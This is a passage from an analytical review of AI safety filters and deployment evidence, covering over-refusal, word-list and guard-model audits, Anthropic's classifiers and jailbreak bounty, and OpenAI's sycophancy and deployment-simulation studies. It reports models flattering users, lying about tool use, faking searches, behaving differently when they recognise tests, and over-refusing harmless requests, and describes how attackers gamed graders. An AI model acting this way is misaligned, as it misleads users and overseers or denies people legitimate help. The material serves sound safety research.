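"Before" means after ordinary safety training without the extra stage. Adding the same harmless lookalikes to the safety training itself helped the 7-billion-parameter model less, raising the share of prompts it answered to 53%.

This is fairly good evidence that much over-refusal is avoidable. But the extra stage lowered Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions from 56% to 51%. The researchers also counted a prompt as answered if a filter found no rejection words in the reply, so a useless reply without an apology would have counted as a success. They used XSTest's harmless prompts in the extra stage, so the improvement on XSTest is unsurprising, but they did not train on OR-Bench.

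Another approach is to intervene only when a request looks risky. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025), a classifier estimates the risk of each request. The system refuses the riskiest requests and leaves the safest alone. For the rest, it monitors the model's reply and steers the model's internal state towards refusal if the reply becomes dangerous. The researchers report more refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones stayed low. Their main score is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. This score is more useful than $F_1$ here because a model that refuses everything gets zero.

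No method can remove the trade-off when a harmful user and a harmless one send exactly the same words. Deniz and colleagues had two people label 200 of their harmful prompts, and the two disagreed on 13. One of the 13 asked for a phishing email, supposedly to train staff to recognise such messages. A company's security team might need that email, but a criminal could make the same request, so a chatbot that can't tell who is asking will sometimes either help the criminal or refuse the security team.

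## Audits of what word lists and classifiers remove

Benchmarks test filters on texts that researchers wrote or selected, so they show little about how much ordinary writing a filter would remove. An audit runs the filter over a large sample of natural text and compares how often it flags text by topic, group mentioned and dialect. Usually nobody has labelled the text as harmful or acceptable, so the audit gives only a flag rate for each kind of text, and people have to read a sample of the flagged text to find out how many flags were wrong.

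### The C4 word list

C4, the web collection in DeepMind's filtering experiment, comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its creators removed every page that contained any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Using it to filter training data removes every page that contains the word "sex", a much greater loss than leaving that word out of search suggestions.

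Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but removed 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that discards a page after one match disproportionately removes long documents on any subject.

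To find out what the removed pages were about, the researchers sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, video games and baby care.

The researchers also searched for mentions of 22 identities, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". They don't give removal rates for these. They use pointwise mutual information,

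$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})},$$

which is zero if pages that mention a group disappear as often as pages in general, and positive if they disappear more often. Sexual orientations had the highest values, above racial and ethnic groups. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of the sampled pages were the kind that the list was meant to catch, but a large minority were not.

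A statistical model sorted the pages by the variety of English they most resembled. The word list removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

These gaps are large, but the dialect labels are unreliable. The model was trained on tweets, and it assigns a page to a dialect by its words. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and the model may label a page as African-American English only because it contains that slur. Part of the gap could therefore arise because the same word causes both the removal and the dialect label. No one checked how many of the removed pages in each dialect were offensive.

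The list also explains little of the absence of African-American English from C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the remaining pages and, judging by the removal rates, would have made up about 0.11% without the list. Almost all of the shortage comes from the pages Common Crawl collected, the other filters, or the model's failure to detect the dialect outside Twitter.

An audit of this kind can't show how the removal affected models trained on C4. Dodge and colleagues expect such models to work poorly on text from and about minorities, but testing that would require training one model on data filtered with the list and another on data filtered without it. The DeepMind experiment doesn't settle this, because all its models were trained on text already filtered with the list. Even without such a test, one effect of the list is visible in T5, a language model trained on C4. Its vocabulary came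 from the filtered pages, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### How much lists and classifiers overlap

Word lists and classifiers can flag different text even when they flag similar amounts of it. In *What's in My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues searched ten collections of training data for toxic language. Depending on the collection, a classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, and a taxonomy of toxic terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%.

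The highest shares flagged by the taxonomy (16.6%) and the classifier (16.5%) are close, but they may come from different collections. The classifier flagged at least 1% of documents in every collection, so where the taxonomy flagged only 0.01%, the classifier flagged at least a hundred times as many. Where the taxonomy flagged 16.6%, the classifier flagged at most 16.5%, so neither method always flags more. The totals also don't show whether the two methods flagged the same documents.

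Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how often three classifiers flagged the same sentences, using sentences that name real people from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The classifier used to filter Dolma, an open training collection, flagged 2,649 sentences. Profanity Check, another open classifier, flagged only 36% of these. Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, and Profanity Check also flagged 90% of those. The classifiers therefore agreed fairly well on the few sentences Perspective scored highest and much less on the rest.

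The researchers also tested two word lists. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words. The five most frequent matches for the other, a list of slurs derived from the hate speech database Hatebase, included "married to" and "of white". Presumably most sentences containing those two phrases were harmless.

The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of this gap comes from pornography that the list was meant to remove, since the occupation with the most removed mentions among Western women was "pornographic actor". No classifier removed as much as 1% of the mentions of any group.

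A filter for "quality" caused much larger losses than any of these. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a classifier to select pages like those that Reddit users had linked to, and it removed 33% to 45% of each group's mentions. It also kept 69% of the sentences that the lists and harm classifiers had flagged.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They searched about 103,000 English documents from the same snapshot for sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin, either directly or by naming a person whose details are in the public database Wikidata.

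They ran four training-text filters on these sentences: the C4 list, the Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also ran three guard models of similar size, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa,

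$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which two systems agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed best, at 0.60. Llama Guard agreed with them only at 0.34 and 0.30, while the C4 word list reached 0.50 with both. The other three filters agreed only weakly with every guard model.

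A list of rude words agrees with two guard models better than a third guard model does. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guard models' decisions are closely associated with the words on such lists. This correlation doesn't show that the guard models merely respond to words, because pornographic sentences often contain listed words and also break most guard models' policies. Even a guard model that interpreted every sentence correctly would therefore agree with the list fairly often.

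Differences in policy probably explain much of the disagreement. Each guard model flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags were for toxic or prejudiced language, which three of the filters do cover, so these are more likely to be sentences the filters should have caught.

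The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged when they mentioned cisgender or transgender people.

| | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The C4 list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often, and also flagged women more often than men. The other three filters showed no such gap for transgender people, so the paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is too broad. In the paper's own table, Llama Guard flagged 18.9% of non-binary mentions and 19.4% of mentions of men, and MD-Judge flagged 23.8% and 31.3%. These figures contradict the paper's description of the guard models as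 more sensitive to every gender other than men.

### Why the flag rates are hard to interpret

The denominator of these percentages is unclear. None of them can be the share of ordinary web sentences that a filter removes, because in the earlier study of the same snapshot, the C4 list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people, far below 48.5%. According to the paper, the rates for each group come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%.

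An audit that looks only at flagged sentences can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a word list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 10 of 1,000 about group B, while a classifier flags 20 other sentences about A and 2 others about B. The list flags sentences about A twice as often, but among sentences flagged by either method, it flags 50% of those about A and 83% of those about B.

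Even with a correct denominator, sentences about different groups would still come from different kinds of page. Suppose a guard model has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate for every group. If 5% of the sentences about one group are pornographic and 20% of those about another are, it will flag 14% of the first group's sentences and 26% of the second's. A filter would then remove more text about the second group, even though the guard model treated similar sentences alike. To separate bias from content, researchers would need to compare false-positive rates between groups, or change only the identity in each sentence and run the systems again.

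The C4 list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard's rate for other regions was 26.2%. The paper doesn't state how many Central American sentences there were, but there were probably at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them and a single flag in a smaller sample would round to at least 0.3%.

However, those sentences may come from very few websites. The word list ignores nationality, so its 99.3% flag rate means that almost every sentence contained a listed word, and most of the listed words are sexual. The sample may therefore consist largely of escort advertisements or pornography, perhaps with the same text repeated many times. Repetition is common on the web. Elazar and colleagues found that 38% of documents in one large collection, OSCAR, were exact duplicates, and that a notice telling visitors to register appeared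 1.8 million times. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many pages the Central American sentences came from, and the confidence intervals for their flag rates treat each sentence as independent. Until someone reads the sentences and counts the sources, this result is poor evidence that guard models are biased against Central Americans.

The researchers gave each guard model a single web sentence as if it were a user's message. Guard models normally judge requests and replies, and the best ones flagged almost no plainly harmless text of that kind in the benchmark tests. The audit's rates for these models therefore don't estimate how often a chatbot would block someone who mentions being transgender. The filter results have a different limitation, because C4's creators applied the word list to whole pages, which are more likely than single sentences to contain a match.

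### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged.

These figures probably exaggerate the systems' errors, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. All the systems are more likely to flag clearly harmful sentences, so the sample is more likely to miss them. Suppose other systems also flag 60% of the sentences a filter flags, and annotators would keep 60% of those sentences and 95% of the rest. Annotators would then keep 74% of everything the filter flagged, but if only 20% of the sampled sentences were also flagged by other systems, the measured figure would be 88%. Weighting each sentence to account for its chance of selection,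 as Pinterest does, would correct for this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

The students agreed on 85% of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they removed similar shares, these figures imply that each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences, that both wanted to remove about 9%, and that at least one wanted to remove about 24%. The share "kept" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers counted split votes, which they don't explain.

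The annotators also followed a different policy from the guard models. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. All three guard models flagged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, but the annotators favoured keeping it because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers. A developer whose policy forbids sexual advertising would agree with the guard models in both cases.

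In one of the clearer errors, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. One annotator pointed out that removing the sentence would take health information away from people with warts. The audit is good evidence that such mistakes occur in natural text, but it can't establish how common they are because it used only two annotators and a sample weighted towards disputes.

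### Dialect with the content held constant

A paired design avoids comparing groups whose texts are about different things. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used one in *Not Safe for All* to test filters that check prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other varieties of English. They ran three learned filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

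| | NSFW-T, false positives | LatentGuard, false positives | OpenAI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African-American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

Learned filters make dialect errors in both directions. NSFW-T wrongly flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African-American English as in standard English, while OpenAI's service missed more harmful ones in African-American English. For NSFW-T and LatentGuard, recall was also 15 to 16 percentage points higher in African-American English, much as if the threshold had been lowered. Catching more harmful prompts is an error only in that the filter treats dialects unequally, though Kim and colleagues call LatentGuard's higher recall "over-flagging".

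The researchers also added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares text and images. NSFW-T's false-positive rate hardly changed, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain its errors. Spelling explains more of the errors made by OpenAI's classifier, since typos alone produced 2.8 points of its 4.6-point fall in recall for Jamaican English.

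The main weakness is the translation, which no native speakers checked. In one harmful prompt, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which adds mild swearing as well as dialect. The researchers had another model translate every prompt back into standard English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity, but the back-translation could easily have removed the added swearing. The harmless Chicano prompts, which produced the largest jump in false positives, also had the lowest CLIP similarity to their originals, at 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two unrelated harmless prompts in the same category.

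Kim and colleagues then trained a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T on standard English alone. Its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training set, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. However, the test was easy because the same model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing. The harmless prompts also came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate benchmark, so the classifier's accuracy of nearly 100% may partly reflect differences in style between those two sources.

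## Records from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems show what happens when real people use a chatbot that has filters or was trained on a score. Almost all of these records come from the developers, since only they can see the conversations. Most published figures give the share of traffic that a system flags, not its false-positive rate, which requires someone to label the traffic.

### Classifiers trained on examples made from written rules

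Anthropic trained guard models on generated examples to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when users tried to get round the models' safety training (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

The researchers start with a "constitution", which lists restricted and permitted kinds of content in plain language. For example, the one for chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every item on both lists. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to add variety, and mix in harmless conversations from contractors. They train one classifier on users' messages and another on the chatbot's replies.

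This differs from OpenAI's rule-based rewards, in which a judge answers questions about each response. Here the written rules determine the training data, and a specialised model does the checking. In Anthropic's tests, the trained classifiers blocked more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a judge. They also cost less and refused less ordinary traffic.

The reply classifier works while the chatbot is still writing. After each token $t$, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end a reply, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Training takes this into account by using

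$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, which makes early training stable, and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through. From then on, a single false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply counts as a mistake about the whole reply.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with outside attackers. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

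The prototype achieved this but refused far too often. It would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the test shows little about a system that people could use.

The graders also had weaknesses. A language model awarded points for each expected detail in an answer, so attackers could score well with very long answers of little practical use. Some of the most successful reports exploited the score this way, much as models do during training.

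Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The chatbot refused over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, compared with the chatbot without classifiers. With so few refusals, sampling error alone means the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

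The 0.38-point increase also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic, so chemistry students would notice the classifiers more than most users would.

### A cheap check followed by a fuller one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which replaces the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the reply together. This helps because a reply can look harmless without the request it answers. But running this larger classifier on every reply took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers added a first check that needs little compute.

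That check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the chatbot's internal state. The chatbot has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. To prevent one odd token from setting off an alarm, training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. On its own, the score of 8 would correspond to a probability of harm of over 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%.

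When the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to the fuller classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, if a chemistry question scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, the combined score is −0.7, or a probability of 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the user would get an answer. About 5.5% of live traffic reached this second stage.

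Combining the scores also improved accuracy, because the mistakes of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. This gain may be slightly exaggerated, since the researchers used the test data to choose each pair's weights in that experiment.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it classified live queries but did not act on the results. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with earlier designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

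| | Computing cost | Live queries flagged | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for requests and replies | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers now need less additional compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the addition at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

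The summary also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, which is harder to accept because the first figure is an increase per conversation and the second is a share of queries. If a typical conversation contained five queries and the flags were independent, 0.05% of queries would mean about 0.25% of conversations. On the other hand, the first figure covers only chemical weapons, and the second system has a broader policy. In the table, which offers a closer comparison, the flag rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Two of the intermediate designs had even lower rates.

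Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can hardly be more than 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure recall on live traffic.

The security results are promising but rest on very few events. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. If it had been as vulnerable as the system with separate classifiers, attackers making the same number of queries would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for attackers changed between rounds. Outside the reward programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, although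 this took considerable effort and automated tools.

A classifier's measured error rate also doesn't cover traffic that never reaches it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no flags were recorded and nobody could notice the problem from a sudden drop in the logs.

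### Broad blocking in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose a very different balance for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model launched in June 2026. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests.

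This is a rate of triggering, so it can't be compared directly with a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, from people writing poetry, who may never trigger the classifiers, to biologists, who may trigger them constantly. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

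Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, the number of biology requests that went to a less capable model fell by about 85%. The company reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no recall figures from before or after the change. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser policy. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model by policy, whatever the user's purpose.

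The classifiers also made the model difficult for outsiders to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because they could not easily tell which model had produced an answer. A chart in the article shows a 100% rate of switching to the less capable model on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

Telling users when a safeguard is active may increase false positives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an apology in which Anthropic explains that it first used some invisible safeguards because it could target them narrowly. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company expected to need broader blocking until its classifiers improved.

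### Names that ChatGPT could not write

Developers also use fixed rules in live systems. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply with an error when it was about to write certain people's names, the best known being "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

ChatGPT's behaviour suggests that a filter was checking its output for an exact match to the name. ChatGPT would write normally until it reached the name and then stop, whatever the subject. A model trained to refuse would more likely have declined at the start or given a reason. This is an inference from its behaviour, since OpenAI gave only a brief explanation.

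If a chatbot keeps inventing crimes about a real person, blocking that person's name is a quick and certain way to stop it. But the rule cannot distinguish a false accusation from an entry in a list of conference speakers, and it affects everyone who shares the name. It would also stop the chatbot from summarising a news article that mentions any of them. A false statement that describes the person without naming them would still get through.

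The case fits both the main advantage and the main weakness of word lists. Users could find the fault by trying one name, and a developer can remove an entry much faster than Anthropic could retrain its biology classifier. But the public evidence consists mostly of users' experiments. It includes no count of blocked replies or comparison with ChatGPT running without the rule, so it can't show how often such rules prevent harm or interrupt harmless conversations.

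### GPT-4o and the approval of its users

A developer can also cause undesired behaviour by training on the wrong score. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives honest criticism of a business plan 1.0 and empty praise 0.4, and users give a thumbs-up to 30% of the criticism and 80% of the praise. If the thumbs-up rate has weight $w$, the totals are

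$$1.0 + 0.3w \quad\text{for criticism and}\quad 0.4 + 0.8w \quad\text{for praise}.$$

Praise gets the higher reward once $w$ exceeds 1.2. Below that weight, adding users' approval does not change which reply scores higher, so a developer might see little harm from the new signal until another change makes praise score higher.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. However, the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the chatbot, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

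Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April, and by 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up reward is a likely cause, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on the same update without that reward, or a figure for how much more often the new model flattered people. The case is stronger evidence of a gap in the tests than of harm caused by this reward.

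### GPT-5's flattery score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic, and used that score as part of the reward in training. The table gives the results for the fast version, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking.

| | Offline flattery score | Change in live prevalence compared with GPT-4o |
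|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | – |

The live figures come from early A/B tests in which OpenAI scored a random sample of replies from real conversations. Because the tests had a control group, they are much better evidence than a comparison of one month's traffic with the next. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the tests don't show how much the new reward contributed to its lower flattery score. OpenAI also gave only relative changes, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

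These results would be much more convincing if one grader had supplied the reward and a separate one, checked against human labels, had measured the outcome. OpenAI does not say in its account of the flattery training whether it did this. Suppose the same grader did both. If 10% of the old model's replies were flattering and the grader caught 80% of those, while 6% of the new model's replies were flattering and the grader caught only 40%, the measured rate would fall from 8% to 2.4%, ignoring false positives. Measured flattery would fall by 70%, but actual flattery would fall by only 40%.

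There is no evidence that this happened to GPT-5. A real A/B test doesn't rule it out, because the grader can still be more accurate on one model than the other even when random assignment has made the two groups of users comparable. Even a separate grader might miss what the first one misses, as the outside judges did in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment.

Penalising flattery could also make a chatbot colder, just as penalising harm can make it refuse too much. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to look for faults in ChatGPT conversations. They found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than the more colloquial GPT-4o but had more problems with conversational tone. The tone finding agrees with users' complaints that GPT-5 was less warm, but it doesn't show that the flattery reward was responsible.

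### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Many of the figures so far describe systems after release. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting such figures before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

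This gives the new model an ordinary mix of requests, whereas most safety tests use prompts chosen to provoke failures. It also makes the test harder to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

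The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 categories, from hate to lying about tool use. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
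|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted a threefold increase that the previous model's rate would not have suggested. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

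To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference between those results and the real rates must come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation but can't know in advance how people will use a new model.

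Coding agents are especially hard to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. In a separate test on 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, a language model imitated the responses of the agents' tools. When it had access to the original files and records, a second model could not distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. The second model chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

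### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well the two methods predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

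The gap is smaller over all 27 cases, where the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The full set matters because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors in the smaller group concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change and was wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the smaller group's 10 remaining cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The prompts' inability to detect a change in extremism is a real weakness, but a larger or harder set might fix it.

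The researchers had publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests, so readers can see which predictions failed. Their first prediction was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the results did not support this prediction. Many rates barely changed, and assuming no change is hard to beat in those cases.

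Their second prediction was that the simulation would give better estimates than the challenging prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047, so a result at least this favourable would occur about 5% of the time if neither method were better. They don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt method after seeing the outcomes. Before that correction, the simulation had given better estimates in 8 of 9 categories. They also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at its results.

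The study also gives a reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons of live traffic. Weekly rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's period of use than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, and users' requests changed too. Without a control group, a developer who sees a rate fall after a release can't tell whether the new model, the instructions or the requests caused it.

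### Errors in the graders

Williams and colleagues handle grader error mainly by scoring the simulated and real replies with the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and the same instructions. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but the published rates are not corrected for cases the graders missed or for false positives.

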